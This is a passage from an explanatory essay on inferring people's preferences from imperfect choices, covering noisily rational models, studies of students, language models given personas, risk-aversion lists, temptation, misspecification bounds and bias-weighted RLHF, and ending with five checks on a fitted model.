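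LaMar's action values allow for the player's own future mistakes, whereas the plain rule assumes perfect choices from the next step onwards. Suppose a player is one jump away from winning and has two winning jumps, each worth 4.9, while stopping is worth 4. A weaker player (τ = 2) stops too early 24% of the time, and a stronger player (τ = 0.5) 8% of the time. One move earlier, the right jump is therefore worth 4.6 to the weaker player and 4.7 to the stronger. Two moves earlier, the gap widens to 4.0 against 4.6, and the weaker player chooses the right jump 32% of the time, compared with 90% for the stronger.

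As in the robot study, τ and the rewards can trade off against each other, so LaMar fixed the reward for winning and the penalty for extra pegs. She left the penalty for each move free to vary and treats it as a measure of motivation, because every further move feels like work to someone who isn't interested in the puzzle.

She then simulated four groups of 200 students, one for each combination of high or low expertise and high or low motivation. The motivated groups lost 0.05 points per move, and the unmotivated groups lost 0.75. Scores alone couldn't separate expert students with low motivation, who averaged 0.73 points, from motivated students with low expertise, who averaged 0.95.

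Their moves were very different, though. Across 200 games, the keen beginners reset the board about 106 times on average and the unmotivated experts fewer than 4 times. When the model estimated both typical expertise and the cost of a move, it distinguished all four groups almost without error. The beginners are like the driver with poor control and the experts like the driver with weak concern, but here we can tell them apart because the beginners try again while the experts give up.

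The result applies to simulated groups, each with a single level of motivation that the model estimated from 200 games. LaMar left classifying individual students by motivation to future work. Her model also could not rank the best players, because students with τ below about 0.4 to 0.5, depending on the board, solved the puzzle perfectly most of the time.

Separating rewards from expertise was much harder with real students. She fitted the model to records of 233 students playing *Microbes*, a game about cell biology. Players steer a microbe through a tank, and before each attempt they can buy it mitochondria, which turn food into energy, or chloroplasts, which make food from sunlight. The right purchases depend on how much food and light the level offers. The model covered purchases, attempts and the decision to stop, but not steering.

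LaMar fixed the rewards in advance in one version and estimated them from the data in another. Across the full sample, the two versions' expertise estimates had a correlation of −0.43, so students who looked more expert in one tended to look less expert in the other. The correlation for another pair of versions was −0.14. The fixed-reward versions also divided students into two clusters, although she had expected a single bell-shaped distribution. She then refitted the estimated-reward versions using only records with at least one purchase.

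The final estimates predicted results on a later test better than a model based on outcomes. But the negative correlations show how much the assumed rewards can affect which students look expert. LaMar also assumed that the students' beliefs were correct, and points out that a student with a misconception will tend to get a very low expertise estimate. A student who thinks that chloroplasts work in the dark may plan well and still look like someone choosing at random.

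### Language models told what to want

Simulated people follow the researchers' model exactly, while real people's preferences are unknown. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, offer a middle ground because nobody built them to follow a particular formula for choice, but researchers can instruct them to care about certain things and then observe thousands of their choices. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) did this in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* with three models, Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B.

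Each model played three games against a scripted partner, and the instructions explained the partner's rule. A game lasted one to five rounds. In every round, both players received 10 tokens and chose a number from 0 to 10.

- In the public goods game, each token a player contributes returns less than one token to that player, but more than one to the two players together.
- In the collective-risk dilemma, both players may lose part of what they kept if their joint contribution falls below a threshold.
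- In the common-pool resource dilemma, players draw on a shared stock that can collapse if they take too much.

Choices also changed an environmental score, which earned no tokens. The researchers described preferences with four parameters: the weights on money, on the gap between the two players' earnings and on the environment, and the share of the money weight given to the partner's earnings.

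They allowed for five kinds of imperfection. The model may choose noisily with temperature τ (their β is 1/τ), count later rounds for less, or look only at the current round with probability ω. It may also favour or avoid whatever it did last time, by an amount *b*, or lapse with probability ε and pick any action at random. With *n* actions available, the probability of action *a* is:

P(*a*) = (1 − ε) × [(1 − ω) × P_full(*a*) + ω × P_one(*a*)] + ε/*n*

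P_full is the noisily rational rule with action values calculated over the rest of the game, and P_one is the same rule with values for the current round only. Both add *b* to the exponent for the previous action. The formula thus combines the noisily rational rule, the constant-slip rule and a simple form of short-horizon planning.

Repetition is the only factor missing from the driver examples so far. Suppose a driver has *w* = 3, τ = 1 and a habit of strength *b* = 1. The driver takes the permitted route 88% of the time after taking it on the previous trip, and 50% of the time after taking a shortcut. In the long run, the driver takes the permitted route on 81% of trips, compared with 73% without the habit. An observer who knew τ but ignored the habit would estimate *w* as 3.4.

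Abels and colleagues estimated preferences and imperfections together by a sampling method similar to the one described above. Their starting beliefs favoured small values of τ, few lapses and full planning, so they presumed that a model chose well unless its choices were evidence against this. The observer in the earlier example likewise began 90% sure that the driver was careful.

To test the estimates, they wrote 24 personas, which are sets of instructions about what to value, such as caring only about the environment. The estimated preferences broadly followed the instructions, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.92 in the three games, but they missed finer differences. Personas with money weights of a third and a half had average estimates of 0.47 and 0.48, respectively. The persona that cared only about the environment, whose environment weight should have been 1, had average estimates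 of 0.88, 0.99 and 0.42 in the three games.

The researchers then predicted choices in scenarios they had left out of the fitting. A model that estimated preferences and imperfections together did better than one that took the instructions as the true preferences and estimated only the imperfections. It also did better than one that estimated preferences but assumed nearly perfect choice. This last result is consistent with the 2020 robot study, in which assuming the wrong expertise distorted the estimated preferences, though here the researchers could score only the predictions, not the estimated preferences.

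They also used the estimates from one game, without adjustment, to predict choices in another, and compared the results with a benchmark, a nearly perfect player with the preferences in the instructions. The transferred estimates predicted the actual choice about as often as the benchmark or more often, with a few exceptions such as transfers from the common-pool game to the public goods game for Muse. In every transfer, they also gave the actual choices higher probabilities than the benchmark did, but this is a weak test because a nearly perfect player gives almost no probability to any action except the one it ranks highest. Predictions of overall results, such as each player's earnings, were more mixed, and every transfer from the common-pool game to the public goods game did worse than the benchmark. Estimates from the collective-risk game transferred best.

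Preferences estimated outside the games were a poorer guide to behaviour in them. The researchers gave the models 15 tests of preferences in which each choice stands alone, ten adapted from established research on people and five designed for the study. Without a persona, all three models gave about equal weight to their own money and the other person's in these tests. In the games, the weight on the partner's money was close to zero. The difference remained in the final round, when there was nothing left to plan for, so a short planning horizon can't explain it. Some methods in the previous section measure a preference in one task and apply it to another, which relies on the two tasks having more in common than these did.

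Abels and colleagues acknowledge the study's limits. The partners followed fixed rules that the models knew in advance, and each persona had only one wording. The instructions also aren't ground truth, because a model might misread them or follow them only partly. The researchers add that joint estimation does not uniquely separate preferences from decision-making.

Predicting choices in a new game rules out some of the strange explanations in Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem. The greedy explanation, on which the player wants whatever it did in each situation, makes no predictions there. The reversed explanation is not ruled out, because a player who wants the opposite and consistently favours the options it likes least would make the same choices in the new game. The results exclude it only because the researchers required τ to be positive before they looked at any choices.

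## Checking the model and recognising a bad fit

Given a record of a driver's trips and a rule for how people make mistakes, an estimation method will return the preferences and expertise that fit best under that rule, even if the rule is wrong about this driver. Misspecification means fitting a model of the person that is false in a way that distorts the estimates. The preference estimates are often distorted because the method has to attribute any behaviour that the rule can't explain as a mistake to what the person wanted.

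### Mistakes that look like caution

Economists often measure how people feel about risk with a list of choices between a safer and a riskier lottery. The riskier lottery gets better further down the list. Most people start with the safer lottery and switch at some point, and the later they switch, the more averse to risk they seem. Several studies with such lists found that people with lower cognitive ability avoid risk more.

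In the 2013 working paper *Risk aversion relates to cognitive ability*, Andersson, Holm and colleagues suspected that the lists produced this result. They used two ten-line lists. In every lottery, a coin toss decided which of two amounts in Danish crowns the person would receive.

| | Safer lottery, every line | Riskier lottery, line 1 | Riskier lottery, line 10 | Where a risk-neutral person switches |
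|---|---|---|---|---|
| List 1 | 30 or 50 | 5 or 60 | 5 or 220 | Line 3 |
| List 2 | 25 or 45 | 5 or 40 | 5 or 215 | Line 6 |

A risk-neutral person cares only about the average payoff. In list 1 the safer lottery pays 40 on average, while the riskier one pays 37.5 on line 2 and 42.5 on line 3, so this person makes two safe choices.

Suppose that Ann and Beth feel the same about risk, but Beth chooses at random on a fraction *e* of the lines. If Ann makes *n* safe choices, we can work out how many Beth makes:

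1. On the *n* lines where the safer lottery suits her, Beth picks it with probability 1 − *e*/2.
2. On the other 10 − *n* lines, she picks it by accident with probability *e*/2.
3. Adding these up, she makes *n* + (5 − *n*)*e* safe choices on average.

So mistakes pull the average number of safe choices towards 5. With the average risk aversion that Andersson and colleagues estimated, Ann makes 3 safe choices in list 1 and 6 in list 2. If Beth has the same risk aversion but chooses at random on 40% of the lines, she averages 3.8 and 5.6. An analyst who only counts safe choices will conclude that Beth is more cautious than Ann in list 1 and less cautious in list 2.

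The same thing happened in the experiment. Denmark's statistics office invited a random sample of adults, about 11% of whom took part. A total of 2,334 people completed the first list online in 2008, and 1,396 of them completed the second online in 2009. Participants also had ten minutes to solve 20 puzzles about patterns of symbols. After the researchers left out people who had picked the same column on every line, the correlation between puzzles solved and safe choices was −0.073 in list 1 and +0.114 in list 2. Among the 905 people who remained in both samples, the correlations were −0.120 and +0.084.

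These correlations are small, but the change of sign is hard to explain as a difference in taste. If people who solve more puzzles liked risk more, they should have taken more risks in both lists.

Andersson and colleagues then fitted a model to both lists together, with one number for risk aversion and another for noise. When they let only risk aversion vary with puzzle scores, high scorers seemed slightly less averse to risk. When they let noise vary too, the link between scores and risk aversion halved and was no longer statistically significant, while high scorers were clearly less noisy. Age seemed unrelated to risk aversion until they let noise vary with age too, which showed that older people were noisier and a little less averse to risk. So modelling mistakes wrongly can hide a real difference in preferences as well as create a false one.

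Random choice may not be the only cause of counts near 5. Some people may tend to switch near the middle of any list, and according to the working paper, much of the earlier evidence fits such a habit. This would be a systematic error, but the safe choices of error-prone people would still misrepresent their tastes.

The published version of 2016 reached the same conclusion. As a remedy, the same team (Andersson, Holm and colleagues, 2020), in *Robust Inference in Risk Elicitation Tasks*, recommend combining lists that are biased in opposite directions with a model in which noise varies between people. Mechera-Ostrovsky, Heinke and colleagues (2022), in *Cognitive abilities affect decision errors but not risk preferences*, pooled 30 studies with 18,422 participants and found no credible link between cognitive ability and risk aversion. Somebody choosing at random would have looked risk-averse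 in 58% of the studies and risk-seeking in 23%. A small real link remains possible, since Lilleholt's meta-analysis found a weak one for choices that involve only gains.

People with low cognitive ability are less likely to own shares, and the reason matters for policy. If they dislike risk, they may be right to stay out of the market. If they are making mistakes, clearer products or financial education could help them.

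An observer could make the same error with the robot driver. Suppose the observer offers the driver detours of 1, 2, 3, ..., 10 minutes and counts how often they take the permitted route. A driver with *w* = 3.5 who never errs takes it three times. A driver with the same *w* who chooses at random on 40% of the trips takes it 3.8 times on average, and so seems to care more about avoiding the restricted area.

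### Choosing doughnuts and preferring the café

Temptation, like a false belief, can lead people to choose the option they like less. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) describes Alice, who sets off by the shortest path to a vegetarian café, passes a doughnut shop and eats there instead. If she had wanted doughnuts all along, she could have gone to a nearer branch.

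They explain Alice's behaviour by hyperbolic discounting, a model in which people divide the value of something *d* steps away by 1 + *kd*. Suppose *k* = 1, and Alice values a doughnut at 10 and the café at 20. The nearer doughnut shop is 4 steps from her starting point, the one on her way is 5, and the café is 7.

1. At the start, the café is worth 20/8 = 2.5 to her, the nearer doughnut shop 10/5 = 2, and the one on her way 10/6 = 1.7. She sets off for the café.
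2. At the door of the doughnut shop on her way, a doughnut is worth the full 10, and the café, now 2 steps away, is worth 20/3 = 6.7. She goes in.

When she sets out, Alice doesn't foresee that the doughnut shop will tempt her. Evans and colleagues also model a walker who does foresee the temptation and takes a longer route to avoid the shop. But if that route also leads towards a closed noodle shop, the walker may have wanted noodles and not known it was closed. An observer who sees only the path can't tell whether the walker was avoiding temptation or heading for a shop they wrongly believed was open.

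Their method estimates preferences, beliefs, discounting and noise together. In one test, a person ate at the doughnut chain on two trips and at the café on one. The method gave a probability of 0.59 that this person preferred the café, which is not much better than a coin toss. That probability rises if the prior gives less weight to heavy noise. A model without temptation inferred a preference for doughnuts and treated the café trip as noise.

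Evans and colleagues also asked 120 people to explain the two walkers' paths, after showing them earlier trips that suggested a liking for the café. Explanations involving temptation got the highest ratings. But the walkers were drawings with no real preferences, so this, like the infant studies, is evidence about how people interpret behaviour.

Someone who smokes every day but wishes they could quit is a more worrying example. An observer could predict almost perfectly how much this person will smoke tomorrow and still be wrong about what they value.

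The bias can be informative, though, if the observer knows about it. Under the figures above, Alice's path shows that the café is worth more than 16 to her, or she would have gone to the nearer doughnut shop, and less than 30, or she would have walked past the other one. If a perfectly consistent person walked to the café, the observer would learn only that it's worth more than 10 to them. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, credit Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) with the general result that knowing which kind of irrationality a person has can make inference more accurate than it would be if the person chose perfectly. The benefit depends on knowing the kind, since an observer who thinks Alice is consistent will get her preference backwards.

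### How close the model has to be

No observer will have a perfect account of somebody's mistakes. Hong and colleagues asked whether a nearly correct account is enough to infer nearly correct preferences. They measured the difference between the model and the person with the KL divergence, which compares the probabilities of the person's actions with those the model predicts and is zero when they match.

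Their worst case is bad. For any task in which actions vary continuously, any record and any assumed model, they prove that a person could exist who differs from the model as little as one likes, but whose inferred preferences are badly wrong. Here is a version of their example:

1. Somebody pushes a lever to any position between 0 and 1. A number θ, also between 0 and 1, says which end they prefer.
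2. The observer sees one push, to 0.9, assumes the noisily rational rule and concludes that θ is near 1.
3. The person in fact follows that rule with one exception. If their θ is below 0.001, they are a billion times as likely to land in a tiny window around 0.9.
4. If the window is a trillionth of the lever's range, even such a person lands there less than once in a thousand pushes, so the rule describes them almost perfectly.
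5. But a push to exactly 0.9 is now much more probable for a θ below 0.001 than for any other θ. An observer who knew about the exception would conclude that θ is near 0.

Nobody's mistakes are likely to sit in a tiny window around the very actions that the observer happened to record. Hong and colleagues say so themselves, and prove a more encouraging result for people whose choices respond smoothly to their preferences. For example, if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, raising the reward of chocolate should never make them prefer vanilla. Under a formal version of this condition, with a constant *c* that measures how sharply the choices distinguish one reward from another:

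average squared error in the reward ≤ (2/*c*) × average KL divergence

The condition doesn't always hold. The paper includes a simple navigation task that violates it, and warns that an observer who relies on the bound in such a case could be badly wrong without knowing it.

For the driver, *c* shrinks as the square of τ grows, so a flaw in the model causes a larger error in *w* when expertise is low. Suppose the driver takes the permitted route on 70% of trips, but a flaw makes the model predict 65% at the true *w*. To match the record, the observer has to raise *w* by 0.23τ, which is an error of 0.23 minutes for a driver with τ = 1 and more than a minute for a driver with τ = 5.

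Hong and colleagues tested the bound on simulated people who steered through a grid or landed a spacecraft in the game Lunar Lander. Some underestimated how often their moves would go astray, some cared too much about the near future, and some were beginners, whose training the researchers had stopped early. In all these cases, small errors in the model led to small errors in the inferred reward.

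They then recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, where the unknown reward was the position of the landing pad. People tended not to allow enough for gravity, and often crashed before they had moved far enough sideways to reach a pad away from the middle. An observer who took them for expert pilots would tend to place the pad too close to the middle. The researchers started with a model of a nearly perfect pilot and mixed in more and more of the human behaviour. As the model came closer to how people played, the error in the estimated pad position fell, and small flaws in the model never produced a terrible estimate.

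This result is encouraging, but the test favoured the method. The researchers pooled the ten people's play into a single imitation, then used it both as the "human" and to improve the model. They didn't test whether a better psychological theory of gravity errors would also improve the estimate. They also assumed that perfect knowledge of the person's mistakes would leave only one possible reward, which sets aside the problem in Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem. Their beginners stayed at one level of expertise, whereas more recent proofs by Abdel Sadek and colleagues cover a person who improves while being recorded.

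### Assuming too much expertise or too little

In the 2020 study of people steering robots, assuming the wrong level of expertise gave far worse results than estimating it. Whether overestimating or underestimating expertise is worse depends on what the observer wants to know.

Suppose an observer is trying to tell whether a driver's preference is *w* = 1 or *w* = 3, and starts at even odds. A driver with *w* = 3 and τ = 2 has about a 13% chance of taking the permitted route on four or fewer of ten trips. If the driver takes it on exactly four, an observer who knows that τ = 2 will be 73% sure of the wrong answer, *w* = 1, and one who assumes that τ = 0.5 will be 98% sure of it.

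If the driver really is careful, with *w* = 3 and τ = 0.5, and takes the permitted route on nine of ten trips, an observer who wrongly assumes that τ = 2 will still be 98% sure that *w* = 3. This observer is only a little too cautious because they underestimate the driver's expertise, whereas the other observer overestimated it and was confidently wrong.

But when the goal is to estimate how much the driver cares, underestimating expertise can do more harm than overestimating it. The driver with *w* = 5 and τ = 3.5 takes the permitted route on 70% of trips. Assuming τ = 1, which overestimates the driver's expertise, gives a *w* of 2.85, about 2 minutes too low. Assuming τ = 10, which underestimates it, gives a *w* of 10.5, more than 5 minutes too high. A helper who relies on that higher estimate will send the robot on ten-minute detours that the driver doesn't want.

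Observers can avoid both errors by measuring expertise with the same kind of response they use to infer preferences. Ghosal and colleagues (2022) studied how τ varies with the kind of feedback people give, such as demonstrating a task, correcting a robot or comparing two results. A driver with clumsy hands may have a high τ at the joystick and a low one when answering questions about the same routes, so an observer shouldn't use the τ from one for the other.

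### Mistakes that repeat

The noisily rational rule treats each choice as independent of earlier ones. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, give the example of someone who can walk to work by three routes, of which B is the shortest, and who takes route A four days running. If the observer knows that the person just wants a short walk, the rule still predicts route B on the fifth day, as confidently as on the first.

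People are more consistent than that, so Laidlaw and Dragan apply the exponential to whole policies instead of single actions:

P(π) ∝ exp(*J*(π) / τ)

Here π is a policy and *J*(π) is its average total reward. Their β is 1/τ. Good policies are more probable, but a person with a flawed policy keeps it. The observer starts with this distribution and updates it by Bayes' rule after each action.

In a much simplified version of the driver example, the observer knows that the permitted route is better. Suppose 95% of drivers take the shortcut on 1% of trips, and the other 5% have a bad habit and take it on 90%. Before the first trip, the probability of a shortcut is about 5%. After one shortcut, the probability of another is 75%, and after two, it is 90%. If every mistake were independent, the probability would stay at 5%.

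The full calculation is much harder because there are far too many policies to list, so Laidlaw and Dragan approximated the distribution with neural networks. They tested this method on records of people playing Overcooked, a game in which two players cook and deliver soup together, in three kitchens. The noisily rational rule predicted players' actions no better than guessing. The new method, which adapted to each player during a game of less than three minutes, did nearly as well as a program that had learned from a separate set of human games.

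In these tests the observer knew what the players wanted, and Laidlaw and Dragan left inferring it to future work. They expect better reward inference, since a rule that can't explain behaviour even when the reward is known is unlikely to find the right reward when it is unknown. I think the inferred reward will also be less certain, because repeated mistakes make a record less informative. Suppose *w* is either 1 or 3, τ is 0.5, and the driver takes the shortcut four times. If the choices are independent, the odds are nearly 3,000 to 1 that *w* = 1. If the driver chose a route once by the same rule and then stuck to it, the four trips count as a single choice and the odds are only 7.4 to 1.

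A more ambitious fix is to learn people's biases from data instead of assuming them. Shah and colleagues tried this in 2019, using demonstrations from many similar tasks. Hong and colleagues describe the result as negative because learning biases without prior knowledge proved difficult. One would expect this from Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem. The 2022 work kept more assumptions. Laidlaw and Dragan assumed that people mostly choose good policies, and Hong and colleagues asked how much harm an uncorrected bias does.

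### Trusting some choices less than others

Another repair is to keep the noisily rational rule but let τ vary from choice to choice. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, apply this to the comparisons used to train language models. People say which of two answers they prefer, and developers infer a reward from these preferences, usually with one fixed τ for everybody.

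Some questions mislead most people in the same direction. In an example by Tversky and Kahneman, Linda is a bright, outspoken woman who cared about social justice as a student. Most people think she is more likely to be a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller. That cannot be right, because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. Under a fixed τ, the majority's answer counts as good evidence of what people want to hear.

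Horter and colleagues ask a language model how likely it is that each recorded preference reflects a cognitive bias. If *D* is that probability, they set:

1/τ = 1 / (1 + exp(−*k*(*m* − *D*)))

The threshold *m* sets how suspicious a choice must look before it loses weight, and *k* sets how abruptly the weight drops. With *k* = 10 and *m* = 0.5, a choice with *D* = 0.1 gets a τ of about 1, while a choice with *D* = 0.9 gets a τ of about 56 and so has almost no influence.

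Earlier methods, such as one by Singhal and colleagues (2024), adjusted τ to the difficulty of the question. Horter and colleagues argue that this is a mistake, because it also discounts people who get a hard question right. Someone with statistical training who answers the Linda question correctly gives unusually good evidence. Horter and colleagues therefore make τ depend on the answer the person chose.

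They tested it on two sets of questions, one of 205 and one of 30,000, that researchers had written to provoke biases. By default, three quarters of the preferences favoured the biased answer. They report that language models trained with the adjustment chose unbiased answers more often than models trained without it, and did no worse on unrelated tasks.

The researchers generated these preferences themselves, marking the biased answer as preferred at a set rate, so the study doesn't show how well the method would pick out people's real mistakes. The method also depends on knowing in advance what a mistake looks like. If the language model mistakes an unusual preference for a bias, the method will ignore what the person wants. A high τ only discards a biased choice, whereas modelling the bias might have made that choice informative, as with Alice.

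I would also treat the formula as a way of weighting evidence, not as a model of how people choose. Suppose one answer is better by 1, and τ is 1 if a person chooses it and 56 if they choose the other. The formula gives a probability of 73% to the first choice and 50% to the second. These add up to more than 100%, so an observer can't use them to predict what a person will do.

### Five checks on a fitted model

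An observer who has estimated a person's preferences and expertise can look for signs of a bad fit in five ways.

1. Predict choices that played no part in the fitting, and pick ones that differ from the rest. The three drivers who fit the same 70% of trips differ only when the detour or the junction changes, so holding out more ordinary trips tests nothing. The observer should also compare the predictions with guessing, which the noisily rational rule failed to beat in Overcooked. Passing this test supports the forecast more than the preferences, as the smoker shows.

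2. See whether the errors bunch. Suppose half of the driver's 100 trips were at dusk, and 27 of the 30 shortcuts happened then. Independent mistakes with one τ would have put about 15 there. Errors that gather at hard junctions suggest that τ should vary with the situation. Errors that always go the same way suggest a false belief, a habit or a temptation. If costly errors are as common as cheap ones, the person may be making slips that don't depend on what is at stake.

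3. See whether the inferred wants track expertise. If beginners all seem to want something that experts don't, the account of mistakes may be at fault. The observer can then change the options so that random choice pushes the estimate the other way, as Andersson and colleagues did with their second list. If the difference between beginners and experts reverses, it came from the options. If it survives, it may be real, since years of driving can change what people care about.

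4. Refit the model with another choice rule, for example one with constant slips, short planning or a separate τ for each person. In the Danish data, the links between personality and risk aversion hardly changed when the researchers let noise vary, so they deserve more trust than the link with puzzle scores. If two rules fit equally well and give a *w* of 3 and a *w* of 8, the honest estimate is that range. Agreement between rules is reassuring only if at least one of them is close to the truth, and the 2020 robot study showed how estimates suffer when the true preferences are missing from the list.

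5. Ask the person. It's best to start with beliefs, such as how long the driver thinks the detour takes, because a wrong answer may explain the shortcuts without any change to *w* or τ. The observer can then ask which of the supposed mistakes the driver would take back. The other four checks can't rule out the reversed driver, but the driver's own answer can, if the observer assumes that people mostly mean what they say.
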